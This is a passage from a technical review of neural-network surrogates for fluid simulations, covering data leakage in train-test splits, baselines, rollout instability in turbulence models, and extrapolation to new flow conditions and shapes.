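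That result doesn't make this network twenty times more reliable, because the 200-step figure is based on how well curves matched at six points, not on the worst of 40,000 cells. At the probe nearest the top wall, the velocity started to drift after about 50 steps. The solver also handled the cells along the walls, while the image networks had to predict the whole field. Nobody has scored the two kinds of network in the same way over the same period.

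### What the last hundred steps can show

The chronological split keeps every test state out of the networks' training data. The hot stream is still advancing at 9 s, so some cells ahead of it warm up for the first time during the test, and a network could not predict their temperatures correctly by reproducing an earlier state.

Khanal and colleagues report no persistence baseline, which makes the quality of the predictions harder to judge. With steps of only 0.01 s, simply repeating the previous state could itself be very accurate. The paper doesn't say how much the temperature changes between steps, so the one-step error of 0.03 K may or may not be lower than the baseline's.

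The air should never be hotter than the hot wall or colder than the cold one, so persistence, which repeats the starting state, can't be wrong by more than the 19.6 K difference between the walls. The rollouts of the change-predicting autoencoder and the larger U-Net had maximum errors of 28.67 K and 21.44 K, so by this measure both did worse than persistence could have done. It is still unclear whether the ConvLSTM-UNet did better than persistence.

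Like any test on held-out future states, this one uses the same starting state, geometry and conditions as the training data. It does not test, for example, a larger temperature difference between the walls, which would drive a faster stream. The test also ends at about the time the hot stream reaches the cold wall, so it does not cover the irregular mixing later in the same simulation. Three-dimensional turbulence differs even more from the flow tested.

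The ten-step figure comes from one rollout, which started at step 901, and the paper reports no repeat training runs with different random seeds. Repeating the experiment might give six steps or sixteen. Even after one successful trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate in new simulations is 95%. Restarting the rollout at many points in the test window would have taken little computation and shown some of the spread, although those rollouts would not be independent.

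All the errors are differences between the surrogate's predictions and the solver's results. Jeon and colleagues mention that other researchers validated this solver against measurements of airflow with a heated wall, but that does not show how accurate the solver is in this cavity. Khanal and colleagues did not compare any prediction with an experiment.

### When the future repeats the past

A chronological split can be a much easier test for another flow than for the cavity. Yang, Vinuesa and Kang (2024) trained a graph network with only 1,177 adjustable parameters on 50 snapshots of the wake behind a cylinder and used it to predict the next 350 (*Model-Agnostic AI Framework with Explicit Time Integration for Long-Term Fluid Dynamics Prediction*, published in the *Journal of Computational Design and Engineering* in 2025). That is seven predicted steps for each training step, which looks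 like the reverse of the cavity result, where 800 training steps gave ten reliable ones.

The wake sheds vortices in a regular cycle of about 29 snapshots, so the training data cover about 1.7 cycles and the test about 12. The network predicts each snapshot from the previous 20, so the 50 training snapshots provide 30 one-step examples, or about one for each snapshot in a cycle. If the wake repeats exactly, every state in the test is close to one in the training data.

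Persistence is too weak a baseline for such a flow. A better one would repeat the last 29 snapshots in a loop. The reported shedding frequency corresponds to a cycle of 28.9 snapshots, so after twelve cycles the loop would be only about one snapshot late. Yang and colleagues compare several ways of training and stepping their network but do not include this baseline, so it is hard to tell how much the network adds.

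The task is still not trivial, since a rollout can lose the shedding rhythm or flatten out. After 100 steps, the simplest version, trained to predict the next state one step ahead, had settled into something like the time-averaged flow and no longer changed. Its mean squared error over the whole field was 0.125. Two versions that predicted the rate of change had slightly higher errors, 0.138 and 0.139, although they got the shedding frequency right to within 6% and 8%. The static prediction therefore had the lowest error of the three, which illustrates Winkler and Stoll's warning about averaged errors.

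The most accurate version combined a two-step formula from conventional solvers with training on short rollouts. Its Strouhal number (the dimensionless frequency) was 0.1434, almost the same as the solver's 0.1438. The abstract reports that mean squared error fell from 0.125 to 0.002, but the first figure is an average over the whole field and the second is an average over seven points in the wake. One intermediate version had an error of 0.070 over the whole field and 0.018 at the seven points, so the change of measure alone accounts for about a factor of four. Between that version and the best one, the error at the seven points fell from 0.018 to 0.002.

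Two further experiments in the same paper show how much the result depends on the set-up. When Yang and colleagues kept every second snapshot, doubling the time step, the best version's error rose from 0.002 to 0.212 and its predicted frequency fell to less than half the true value. They attribute this to the coarser sampling. Another possible cause is a shortage of examples, because 25 snapshots would provide only five examples if the network still read 20 snapshots at a time.

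In the other experiment, they trained one network on three cylinder flows with different speeds and diameters. The error on the original flow rose to 0.026, about thirteen times as high as before, and the errors on the other two were 0.051 and 0.042. The predicted frequencies stayed within about 4% of the true ones. All three tests used later snapshots of flows in the training set, so none involved a new cylinder.

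The 350-step and ten-step results therefore measure different things. The 350 steps are a rollout through twelve repetitions of a known cycle, scored by an average over seven points, whereas the ten steps cover a small part of an event that happens once and are scored by the worst cell on the grid.

### Leakage between neighbouring snapshots

Both studies at least trained on earlier snapshots and tested on later ones. Many others split a simulation's snapshots at random, so most test snapshots have a training snapshot just before or after them. With 80% of the snapshots in the training set, the chance that both neighbours of a test snapshot are outside it is $0.2 \times 0.2$, or 4%. If the flow changes little between snapshots, the network can score well by reproducing a neighbouring training snapshot. This is called leakage, because the training set contains information about the test data.

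An ocean simulation shows how large the effect can be in a flow. In *From Sea Surface Height to Velocity*, Yaradoddi, Wang and Serghine (2026) trained U-Nets to infer the current about 50 m below the surface from sea surface height, temperature and wind. The inputs and output are from the same moment, so this is not a forecast, but the snapshots are an hour apart and information leaks between the training and validation sets in the same way. In a random 80/20 split, 96% of the validation patches had a training patch from the same place one hour earlier or later.

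They then tried to predict each validation patch without a network, by interpolating in time between the nearest training patches. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in current speed. The geostrophic estimate, the standard textbook method, computes the current from the slope of the sea surface and the Earth's rotation.

| Method | Test data | Error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation between neighbouring hours | Random patches | 0.0132 |
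| U-Net using the slope of the sea surface | Random patches | 0.0138 |
| U-Net using the height of the sea surface | Random patches | 0.0160 |
| U-Net using the slope, trained on an earlier period | Later period | 0.0646 |
| Geostrophic estimate | Later period | 0.0687 |
| Final U-Net, trained on an earlier period | Later period | 0.0486 |

On the random split, interpolation beat both U-Nets. When the nearest training patch was two hours away instead of one, the networks' errors nearly doubled, while the error of the geostrophic estimate, which uses no training data, did not. On a later period, the slope-based U-Net's error was 4.7 times its random-split error and only slightly lower than that of the geostrophic estimate. Some of that increase may reflect a real difference between the two periods, such as the season, but since interpolation did better on the random split, the U-Net's score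 there was not evidence of skill.

The chronological split also led to a better model. Yaradoddi and colleagues rotated and cropped the training images, had the network predict only the departure from the geostrophic estimate, and penalised errors in the velocity's derivatives. These changes reduced the error on the later period to 0.0486 m/s, 29% below that of the geostrophic estimate. This error is still about three and a half times the random-split error of a network that barely beat the geostrophic estimate on the later period.

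In a periodic flow, a test image can have near copies in the training data even if its neighbours in time are excluded. Sunderhaft, Frank and Davis (2024), in *Deep Learning Improvements for Sparse Spatial Field Reconstruction*, trained networks to fill in a whole flow field from a few sensor readings. One of their data sets has 5,000 images of a cylinder wake that repeats about every 1,200 images, so adjacent images differ by only 0.3 degrees of phase. Earlier papers had split these data at random. Sunderhaft and colleagues assigned whole blocks of consecutive images to training or testing, which removes most of the close neighbours but leaves the near copies from other cycles.

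Their results suggest that the network relied on this repetition. With 50 sensors in positions used during training, their best model had a relative $L_2$ error of 3.5% on held-out images. The error rose to 85% when the sensors were in new positions, although the flow was the same. They suspect overfitting, since the data contain only about four cycles and testing and validation take up two of them. In a turbulent channel flow, which never repeats and so gave the network no cycle to memorise, the error was about 60% for both trained and new sensor positions.

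Some recent turbulence studies use stricter splits. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) divides a channel into five strips across its width. Training uses the first 20 snapshots of three strips, and testing uses the last five snapshots of a different strip, so the two sets share no locations or times. A large eddy can still extend across neighbouring strips or last from one period into the next.

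Testing on a separate simulation avoids a shared history between the training and test data. *A Hybrid Generative Reduced-Order Model for the Minimal Flow Unit* (2026) covers turbulence in a very small channel. It uses 17,246 snapshots from one run for training and validation, and 17,369 from a second run for testing. It also checks that the two runs are about equally complex, so that a difference in error does not simply reflect an easier test.

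## Rollout experiments: why predictions fail and how far training delays it

In the heated cavity, rollout errors mostly added up from step to step. Rollouts of three-dimensional turbulence can fail more abruptly, and *Staying on the Attractor*, by Yilong Dai and colleagues, investigates why. The flow is turbulence on a 128 × 128 × 128 grid in a periodic box, where fluid leaving through one side re-enters through the opposite one. Random forcing of the largest eddies keeps the turbulence from dying away.

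The main surrogate is a U-Net with 28 million parameters that predicts how the flow changes over one step. Each step covers 0.05 turnover times, where one turnover time is how long a large eddy takes to turn over once. Dai and colleagues ran a rollout from each of three held-out simulations until it failed. After ordinary one-step training, the median time to failure was 21 steps, or about one turnover time.

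### Blow-up, freezing and drift

The rollouts failed in three ways. In a blow-up, the kinetic energy rises far above its normal range. The baseline network's energy was 1.01 times its starting value at step 5 and 32.6 times by step 20. In a freeze, the network returns its input almost unchanged, so the flow stops changing while its energy stays normal. In statistical drift, the flow keeps changing and its energy stays plausible, but other statistics become wrong. One rollout drifted to twenty times the correct enstrophy, which is the average squared vorticity and measures how strongly the small eddies spin.

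The study counts a rollout as blown up when its energy leaves the range from about one seventh to seven times its starting value, which is generous because the true flow's energy stays between 0.70 and 1.36 times its mean. It counts a rollout as frozen when the state changes by less than 3% per step for three steps in a row, whereas the true flow changes by 10% to 25% per step. Energy alone would be misleading, because a Fourier neural operator kept its energy in range for 408 steps although it had frozen by step 17. Neither criterion detects drift, so a rollout can have wrong statistics long before it counts as failed.

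### Chaos is too slow to explain the failures

Turbulence is chaotic, but chaos amplifies errors too slowly to explain the blow-ups. The difference between two solver runs that start 0.1% apart takes 1.15 turnover times to grow by a factor of $e$. At that rate, an error of 5%, roughly the baseline's one-step error, would grow to about 14% over the baseline's lifetime of about one turnover time. In the same time, a blow-up multiplies the energy by more than seven.

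To look for the cause of the failures, Dai and colleagues added a tiny disturbance to a true state and measured how much it grew in one step, both for the solver and for one baseline network, which failed at step 13.

| Disturbance | Amplification by the solver | Amplification by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Worst direction found for each | 1.036 | 2.86 |
| Random small-scale noise | 0.417 | 1.04 |
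| The network's own one-step error | 0.94 | 1.06 |

Each state consists of about eight million numbers, so it can be disturbed in a great many ways, and the network will fail if it is badly wrong about even a few of them. The disturbance that grew most in the network was almost perpendicular to the one that grew most in the solver, which means the network had an instability of its own rather than an exaggerated version of a real one. The likely reason, as with the Lorenz system, is that training states on the attractor (the set of states the flow visits once its start-up transient has died away) carry little information about how a state slightly off it should change. For example, viscosity removes more than half of any small-scale noise in one step, but the network removed none of it.

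With a one-step error of 0.05 and an amplification of 2.86, the rollout bound guarantees that the error stays below 100% for only three steps. The network lasted longer, presumably because the direction in which it amplifies errors most changes from one state to the next. Dai and colleagues also tested whether gradual violation of mass conservation caused the failure. When they corrected every output to make the fluid exactly incompressible, the rollout lasted 14 steps instead of 13.

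### Older remedies and their limits

Several older remedies expose the network to imperfect states during training or clean up its output:

- **Noise injection** adds random noise to the input but keeps the original next state as the target.
- **The pushforward trick** lets the network take one step and uses the output as the input for a second step. The target is still the stored reference state, and training adjusts the network only through the second step.
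- **Unrolled training** runs the network for several steps, compares each prediction with the reference solution and adjusts the network through the whole chain.
- **Iterative refinement** makes an ordinary prediction and then removes errors from it in several further passes. Diffusion models work similarly but start from random noise, which they gradually turn into a prediction guided by the previous state.

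The first three remedies share a flaw. Let $x$ be a true state, $\tilde{x}$ a disturbed version of it and $S$ the solver's map over one step. These remedies train the network to turn $\tilde{x}$ into $S(x)$, the next state of the undisturbed flow, but the correct answer is $S(\tilde{x})$. For small-scale noise the difference is minor, because the solver would remove most of the noise. The network's own errors are mostly in the large eddies, and the solver carries about 94% of such an error into the next state, so the target is wrong by nearly the full size of the error the network is supposed to learn to handle.

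Unrolled training also needs a lot of memory, because the computer has to store the intermediate results of every step. Nie and Suzuki (2026), in *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability*, measured the memory and time needed for a two-dimensional cylinder wake. One-step training took 3.0 GB and 8 minutes, five-step rollouts took 12.3 GB and 62 minutes, and ten-step rollouts took 23.4 GB and 113 minutes. Long training rollouts would be even harder on a three-dimensional grid.

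Refinement and diffusion require more computation when the surrogate is in use, because each step needs several passes through the network. The refinement method in Dai and colleagues' comparison needed five.

### Training on states off the attractor

Dai and colleagues' own method, off-attractor supervision, uses the correct target $S(\tilde{x})$. It starts from the trained baseline network and has four steps:

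1. **Find states where the network goes wrong.** Some come from the network's own rollouts, 4 to 32 steps in. Others come from deliberate attacks, in which an optimiser alters a true state by 5% so as to make the network freeze, amplify errors or violate physical laws. A third group consists of true states disturbed in directions that the solver either amplifies or strongly damps.
2. **Make each state usable by the solver.** This means removing waves too fine for the grid and making the velocity field incompressible.
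3. **Compute each state's own future.** The solver advances each state by four network steps and saves the results.
4. **Continue training.** These examples fill 30% of the training samples, and ordinary one-step examples fill the rest.

A retrained network makes different mistakes, so the process has three rounds. Dai and colleagues collected the network's rollout states again after the first round. The final set contains only 242 starting states: 132 from rollouts, 66 from attacks and 44 from the solver's directions. The solver runs once for each state, after the search. It can be an ordinary solver, whereas some earlier methods needed one that could pass gradients back to the network during training. Building the set took about as long as two of the 48 passes through the training data.

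All the methods in the next table used the same network design and data. The others started from the trained one-step network and trained for as long again, so they had twice as much training. The errors at step 15 are relative $L_2$ errors, and the enstrophy column gives the ratio of predicted to true enstrophy late in the first 200 steps.

| Training method | Error at step 15 | Median steps to failure | Turnover times | Enstrophy ratio |
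|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step only | 3.50 | 21 | 1.1 | 932 |
| Noise injection | 1.28 | 29 | 1.5 | 576 |
| Pushforward trick | 1.14 | 24 | 1.2 | 1,771 |
| Unrolled training | 0.83 | 89 | 4.5 | 33 |
| Iterative refinement | 1.03 | 88 | 4.4 | 18 |
| Off-attractor supervision | 0.74 | 721 | 36 | 7.4 |

(The refinement rollout froze at step 88, and its energy left the permitted range at step 110.)

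The gain is much larger than the variation between training runs. Five runs of the new method had median failure times between 705 and 784 steps, while three runs of unrolled training had medians of 52, 89 and 259. The noise, pushforward and refinement results come from single runs, so small differences among them are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Two controls make it unlikely that extra training or data explains the improvement. When Dai and colleagues continued training on ordinary states only, the network lasted 38 steps. When they added 984 frames from new simulations, slightly more than the 968 the solver had computed for the new method, it lasted 47 steps. More data from the attractor evidently did little to correct the network's behaviour away from it.

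The choice of training states also affects how and when a rollout fails. Without any rollout states, the network blew up at step 54. A network given only states from its own rollouts kept its energy in range for 674 steps but froze at step 86. Adding the attack states delayed the freeze to step 139, and adding the solver's directions eliminated it. Freezing returned, at a median of 635 steps, when states from 64 and 96 steps into a rollout were included.

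Attacks designed to prevent freezing were harmful when used alone. A network trained on them blew up after 10 steps, compared with 13 for its baseline, because the attacks pushed it to change the flow without limiting the size of the change.

The method also worked on a second flow with a lower Reynolds number, where the time to failure rose from 77 steps to 540. It helped the Fourier neural operator much less, raising its time to failure only from 17 steps to 35, and its predictions still froze. Both flows have low Reynolds numbers for turbulence, because a 128-cubed grid can't resolve the smallest eddies of a more turbulent flow. Nobody knows yet whether the gain would hold in flows closer to engineering conditions.

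### Surviving is different from being accurate

A rollout of 721 steps covers 36 turnover times, far beyond the predictability horizon. When two true flows start 0.1% apart, their correlation stays above 0.9 for seven turnover times (140 steps) and falls below 0.5 after ten (200 steps). By step 721, no forecast with a realistic starting error could still match the reference solution.

The best network's predictions stopped matching the flow much earlier than that. Their error passed 100% at around step 20 and levelled off near 130%, not far below the 141% expected for two unrelated fields of equal strength. The new training made survival 34 times longer, but the time before the error reached 100% rose only from less than 15 steps to about 20.

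The network's predictions fail sooner than chaos alone would make them. For two fields of equal strength with correlation $c$, the relative error is about $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, so an error of 100% corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Two true flows that start 5% apart take about 120 steps to reach that level, six times as long as the network, because the network adds a new error of about 5% at every step. Even without amplification, twenty such errors can add up to 100%. The measured amplification after the new training was 1.01, for which the rollout bound guarantees about 18 steps, close to the roughly 20 observed. Making this network accurate for longer would therefore require a smaller one-step error, since almost no excess amplification is left to remove.

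(The network also doesn't know the random forcing, but this is a minor handicap. Different forcing changes the next state by less than 1%.)

A network's statistics still matter beyond the horizon. The best network's statistics were better than those of the others, but its enstrophy was 7.4 times too high late in the first 200 steps. Dai and colleagues define drift as an enstrophy ratio outside the range 0.5 to 2, so by their definition even this network had drifted long before step 721. One cause is that it still passes on small-scale noise almost unchanged, with an amplification of 1.01 compared with the solver's 0.417.

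Other statistics were closer to their correct values. Eight rollouts from slightly different starting states should spread apart as the true flows do. Their spread was about three times too large at step 100 but 91% of the correct value at step 200.

The figure of 721 steps also depends on how far the energy may stray before a rollout counts as failed. For one training run, Dai and colleagues recalculated the failure times with limits from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10. The new method lasted 2.9 to 8.5 times as long as unrolled training, depending on the limit. The ranking of the methods did not change for limits wider than a factor of 2, but a single ratio makes the size of the advantage look more certain than it is.

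### A plasma surrogate over five correlation times

Some turbulence surrogates appear to stay accurate for longer. *GKFieldFlow* (Ashourvan, 2026) trained a network on turbulence in the hot plasma of a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device. The reference solver is gyrokinetic, so it averages over the fast circling of charged particles around magnetic field lines. The network predicts the electric potential and the flows of heat and particles that the turbulence causes.

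Its rollouts lasted 1,400 steps without blowing up. The steps are short, so this covered about five autocorrelation times (the time the turbulence takes to lose its resemblance to its earlier state). At the end, the amplitudes of the different waves were within about 13% of the correct values, and errors in the heat and particle flows had grown only gradually. The network needed about 250 times less processor time than the solver.

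Several features of the set-up probably helped. The network takes the last 20 states as input instead of one, which roughly halved its error in the heat and particle flows. Training included short rollouts. The data also keep only 17 of the solver's 324 radial waves and a quarter of its points along the field lines. This leaves out most of the fine structure, which can destabilize other surrogates.

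However, all the data come from one simulation. The rollouts started at times spread across the steady part of that simulation, and Ashourvan describes no separate test period. Even after five autocorrelation times, the example rollouts matched the timing and height of peaks in the heat flow. Such agreement would be surprising in strongly chaotic turbulence. The large waves in this plasma may be unusually predictable, or the network may have memorised parts of the run. A test on a second simulation would help distinguish these explanations.

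### One-step error as a guide to stability

In the turbulence experiments, selecting networks by one-step error would have led to the wrong choice. Researchers often use this measure because it is quick to compute and is usually what training minimises. But the network that lasted 721 steps had the highest one-step loss of any U-Net in the comparison, 1.7 times the baseline's. Amplification in the worst direction predicted time to failure much better. Across seven networks, the rank correlation between the two was −0.93, where −1 would mean that higher amplification always went with earlier failure. All five networks with an amplification above 2 failed within 76 steps. Seven networks are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits the rollout bound.

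Biswas found a similar gap between short and long predictions on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The five networks had median squared errors between 0.050 and 0.063 early in the rollout, but between 0.095 and 0.701 over the full rollout. One simple feed-forward network had an error only 4% above the best network's early on, but two and a half times as large over the full rollout.

Measuring amplification on true states can also be misleading. The LSTM in that comparison, a network that carries an internal memory from step to step, damped small disturbances when Biswas tested it on true states. During rollouts, though, disturbances grew faster in the LSTM than in most of the other networks, probably because its errors had carried it to states where it behaved differently. One-step error was still informative, since the two solver-like designs did best on both one-step bias and rollouts.

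If amplification matters so much, training can penalise it directly. The simplest way is to limit how strongly each layer of the network can amplify its input, but this also smooths out sharp features such as shock waves. Nie and Suzuki let the strength of the penalty vary across the flow. At each point, their training loss is

$$\tfrac12 e^{-s_1}\lVert u-\hat u\rVert^2+\tfrac12 e^{-s_2}\lVert J\rVert^2+\tfrac12(s_1+s_2),$$

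where $\hat u$ is the predicted state, $u$ the reference and $J$ the network's Jacobian. The network learns $s_1$ and $s_2$ during training. A large $s_2$ weakens the penalty on amplification, which helps near a shock, but the last term discourages the network from doing this everywhere. To avoid computing the full Jacobian, they estimate its size from a random vector $v$ whose entries are all 1 or −1. The average of $\lVert Jv\rVert^2$ over such vectors equals $\lVert J\rVert^2$, and one random vector per training step is enough in practice.

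They tested this on Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of waves that steepen into shocks. After 50 steps, the four networks had errors between 7.3% and 10.0%. After 200 steps, the errors were 14.9% for the network with the varying penalty, 20.3% with a uniform penalty, 25.0% with no penalty and 30.3% with the layer-by-layer limit. In a separate test of single steps at low viscosity, the network with no penalty had by far the lowest error, at 0.9% against 2.7% to 3.6% for the others, but this advantage did not carry over to long rollouts.

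On the cylinder wake, Nie and Suzuki met the same trade-off between freezing and blow-up as Dai and colleagues. The varying penalty alone damped the flow until it stopped changing, while training on ten-step rollouts alone led to irregular motion. Combining the penalty with five-step rollouts gave an error of 10.6% after 200 steps, compared with 37.4% for ten-step training. (This was at a Reynolds number above the training range.)

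The plasma study also reports that one-step error failed to predict rollout quality, but its evidence is weaker. Two networks had nearly equal one-step errors in the heat and particle flows, yet one was clearly better in rollouts. That network also had the lower one-step error in the electric potential, 0.0193 against 0.0219. Only the potential feeds back into the next step, so the one-step error in the potential would have identified the better network.

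Averages over many test cases can hide instability in another way. In *A Study on the Stability Limits of Graph Neural Network Surrogates*, Maassen van den Brink (2026) trained graph networks on a linear equation that describes how a substance moves with a flow and diffuses. This equation is not chaotic, but some rollouts still blew up. The solver's runs were stable, so those failures must have come from the networks.

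Whether a rollout blew up depended strongly on the CFL number, roughly the number of mesh cells that the flow crosses in one time step. In each round of updates, mesh points in a graph network exchange information only with their neighbours, so a network with four rounds can't use information from eight cells away, even if the flow carries material from there in a single step. In the experiments, the highest stable CFL number was slightly above the number of rounds and rose with it.

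Adding a coarser mesh extends this reach. With eight rounds in total, networks with one coarse level had average squared one-step errors between 0.066 and 0.110 (scaled by the time step), compared with 0.167 for a network without one. They also stayed stable in faster flow but became less stable when diffusion was strong, a weakness that could not have been inferred from their lower average error. A network with two coarse levels did not blow up in either kind of test, except in one extreme case where every network diverged. Maassen van den Brink treats the limits for diffusion as only indicative, because they varied widely and the reference solver adds artificial damping.

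## Tests on new flow speeds, shapes and boundary conditions

Engineers mostly want surrogates for flows that nobody has simulated yet, with a new speed, shape or inflow. Some of these changes only rescale a flow from the training data, while others change how the flow behaves.

### A tenfold jump in Reynolds number

In *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers*, Shi (2026) trained networks on 4,000 simulations at a Reynolds number of about 1,000 and tested them on 500 at about 10,000, changing only the viscosity. The simulated flow is two-dimensional, with steady forcing, on a 64 × 64 periodic grid. Each network received ten true states and predicted the next ten in a rollout.

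Shi also tested a baseline with no learned model of how the flow evolves. It stores 156,000 pairs of consecutive states from the training simulations. It predicts by finding the stored state most similar to the current one and copying the state that followed. Other versions instead add the change that followed the stored state to the current state. The versions measure similarity on the raw field, on 36 principal components (a linear summary of the field), or on a 64-number code from an autoencoder.

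| Method | Error at the training Reynolds number | Error at 10,000 | Error at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | – | 61.08% | 64.93% |
| Fourier neural operator | 1.11% | 46.68% | 63.08% |
| Retrieval, principal components | – | 41.77% | – |
| Retrieval, raw field | – | 41.01% | – |
| Retrieval, autoencoder code | – | 38.34% | 65.65% |
| U-Net | 3.00% | 34.72% | 58.85% |

The retrieved changes all come from the low-Reynolds-number simulations used to train the Fourier neural operator. The training data therefore contained information that was useful at the higher Reynolds number, and the operator did not use it. Because the operator did worse than a lookup table, this test gives little evidence that it learned dynamics that carry over to new conditions. But retrieval is no substitute for a solver, because its errors are far too large for most engineering. Over 20 steps, the best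 retrieval version had an average error of 66.6%, barely better than persistence at 68.5%.

Accuracy at the training Reynolds number was a poor predictor of accuracy at a new one. The Fourier neural operator was the more accurate of the two networks at the training Reynolds number but the less accurate after the shift. When Shi trained a U-Net for 50 passes through the data instead of 10, its error at the training Reynolds number fell from 3.32% to 1.47%, but its error at a Reynolds number of 10,000 stayed at 33.86%.

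Most of the avoidable retrieval error came from drift. When Shi searched the database with the true current state instead of the predicted one, the error fell from 38.3% to 26.5%. With the true state, the borrowed changes pointed in roughly the right direction at every step, with a cosine similarity of about 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match). In ordinary rollouts, the similarity had fallen to −0.07 by the tenth step. The borrowed changes were also too weak, averaging 41% of the true size, but this shift is much more than a change of scale. Doubling the borrowed changes only reduced the error from 26.5% to 24.3%, and even the best possible rescaling of the Fourier neural operator's output left its error at 46.4%.

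Shi attributes the U-Net's lead to its links between coarse and fine detail. The comparison can't show whether this is the cause, because the U-Net had about 17 times as many parameters as the Fourier neural operator, and a change in training settings alone lowered its error from 37.1% to 33.9%.

Smaller shifts reduce accuracy less. *Modeling Fluid Dynamics with Physics Pre-trained Operator Learning* (2025) extends experiments on two-dimensional flow at Reynolds numbers of up to 4,000 to a Reynolds number of 8,000. At 8,000, the correlation between prediction and reference at the last step was about 0.8, and training on ten simulations at that Reynolds number raised it to nearly 0.9. Without extra training, the final correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.66 as the forcing amplitude rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

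### A film that follows its boundary and a wake that does not

Winkler and Stoll trained eight surrogates on two flows, the slurry film under a silicon wafer and the wake behind a cylinder. In both, the boundary speed rises in stages over one second, and the surrogate receives this schedule as input. One, a DeepONet, predicts the whole field directly. The other seven predict a compressed code, which a fixed decoder turns back into a flow field. Some predict all times at once, while others step forward in time, using each prediction as input for the next.

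The film score is the relative error in cumulative wall shear stress, which is the drag of the slurry on the wafer added up over time. This quantity is related to how much material polishing removes. The wake score is shedding power, the share of the true velocity fluctuations that the prediction retains. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a predicted wake without vortices.

| Surrogate | Film error, random test cases | Film error, fastest rotation | Shedding power, random test cases | Shedding power, fastest inflow |
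|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct DeepONet, one shot | 2.7% | 3.2% | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| GRU, one shot | 9.9% | 9.1% | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| S4D, one shot | 37.6% | 35.5% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| S4D, stepping | 13.0% | 12.3% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Mamba, stepping | 14.3% | 12.0% | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| GRU, stepping | 16.7% | 15.1% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Simple network, stepping | 41.9% | 177.5% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Linear map, stepping | 79.6% | 84.8% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

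(GRU, S4D and Mamba are three kinds of network layer that carry a memory along a sequence. Here they read the boundary schedule.)

No surrogate was best on both flows. The direct DeepONet was by far the best on the film but erased the vortices from the wake. Results from the GRU and S4D networks show that performance on the wake depended on how the models treated time. Both networks lost almost all the shedding when they predicted all time steps at once, but kept about 90% of it when they advanced step by step.

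The film settles about 1.6 milliseconds after any change at its boundary, so the current boundary speed determines the flow almost completely. Stepping has no benefit for the film and lets errors build up. The wake, however, oscillates on its own, and the timing of its vortices depends on the flow's whole history. A stepping network's current state contains that timing, whereas a one-shot network has to infer it from the inflow speed and schedule.

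The training data were too sparse for the network to learn how the timing of the oscillations depends on inflow speed. Winkler and Stoll simulated 46 speeds. After three seconds, the oscillations at neighbouring speeds differed in timing by 0.79 of a cycle on average. A smooth function of the speed can only follow the timing if this difference is less than half a cycle. Meeting that limit at three seconds would take 72 speeds, and later times would need more. With fewer speeds, the network averages over the possible timings, and averaging an oscillation over its whole cycle removes it.

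The surrogates extrapolated better when new conditions rescaled a flow than when they changed it. In the film tests, faster rotation mostly rescales a known solution, and the direct DeepONet's error barely rose while the errors of several other surrogates fell. In the wake test, the best surrogate's shedding power fell from 0.90 to 0.75 at a Reynolds number only 25% above the highest in training.

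This is still a partial success, because the S4D network's shedding frequency was off by only 1.5%. Compressing and decoding the true flow would alone have left 74% of the power, so the part of the network that steps forward in time apparently lost almost none of the oscillation's strength, although the timing drifted.

The comparison lacks a network that steps the full field, which might have performed best on both flows, because Winkler and Stoll could not get one to train stably. Some tests were also small, with 15 cases in each film test and only ten distinct speeds in the wake extrapolation. All the boundary schedules were staged ramps of the same type as in training, so it is unknown how these surrogates would respond to a sudden stop or an oscillating inflow.

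### What an average error can hide

Choosing a surrogate by average error would have led to the wrong choice for the faster wake. The direct DeepONet predicted no vortices, yet its root-mean-square error was 1.10, compared with 1.29 for the S4D network, which kept three quarters of the shedding power. On the random test cases, the DeepONet's error was also lower, at 0.66, compared with 0.94 for the simple stepping network, which kept 84% of the power. As the earlier calculation with a delayed sine wave showed, predicting an oscillation in the right place but at the wrong time can give a larger error than predicting no oscillation.

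The same score can also overstate the error of a good prediction. Vortices behind a cylinder can shed in two mirror-image patterns, half a cycle apart, and at speeds beyond the training range the network has no information about which pattern to predict. Reflecting the S4D prediction brought it closer to the reference in 63 of the 200 extrapolation cases. Scoring each case with the better of the original and reflected predictions reduced the error by 14%.

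On the film, the direct DeepONet was the best surrogate and had the lowest average error, but average error understated its lead. Its error was 1.4 times smaller than the stepping GRU's over the whole field and six times smaller in wall shear stress.

Winkler and Stoll therefore score several failures separately. Besides lost amplitude, they check whether the network produces false vortices before the real ones form, whether shedding starts late, and whether the spatial pattern is wrong. These failures don't always occur together. The S4D stepping network kept as much shedding power as the GRU but produced more false motion before the vortices formed. An accurate frequency isn't enough either, since the frequency was almost perfect in the test where a quarter of the power was missing.

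### Repaying the training data

A fast surrogate saves computation only after enough use to repay the simulations it trained on. If a solver run takes $t_s$, a surrogate prediction $t_p$ and training $t_{\text{train}}$, and the training set contains $N$ simulations, the break-even number of queries is

$$Q^* = \frac{N t_s + t_{\text{train}}}{t_s - t_p}.$$

The break-even point $Q^*$ is about 70 for Winkler and Stoll's film and about 646 for the wake. Training the best networks took less than two hours in each case, so nearly all the upfront time was solver time, 789 hours for the film and 498 for the wake. $Q^*$ is therefore close to the number of training simulations, however fast the surrogate is.

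This count leaves out the validation and test simulations, which are needed to judge whether the surrogate can be trusted. Including them raises the break-even point to about 100 queries for the film and 922 for the wake. The count also leaves out the computation spent on finding good network settings. But an engineer who needed the training simulations anyway would benefit almost immediately. A preliminary test with smaller training sets suggests that accuracy levels off well before the full number of training simulations, which would lower the break-even point.

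### New shapes in unsteady flow

*Predicting Time-Dependent Flow Over Complex Geometries Using Operator Networks* tested a DeepONet on 262 shapes that were not in its 841 training simulations. The shapes ranged from smooth curves to irregular outlines with sharp corners. The network received the latest velocity field and the distance from each grid point to the surface.

When given the true state at each step, the network predicted the next one with an error of about 5% throughout the simulation. In rollouts, where it worked from its own earlier predictions, the error grew from about 5% to 55% over 60 steps. At points close behind the body, the predicted velocity stayed in phase with the reference for the first 20 to 30 steps and then drifted. The network ran up to 1,000 times faster than the solver.

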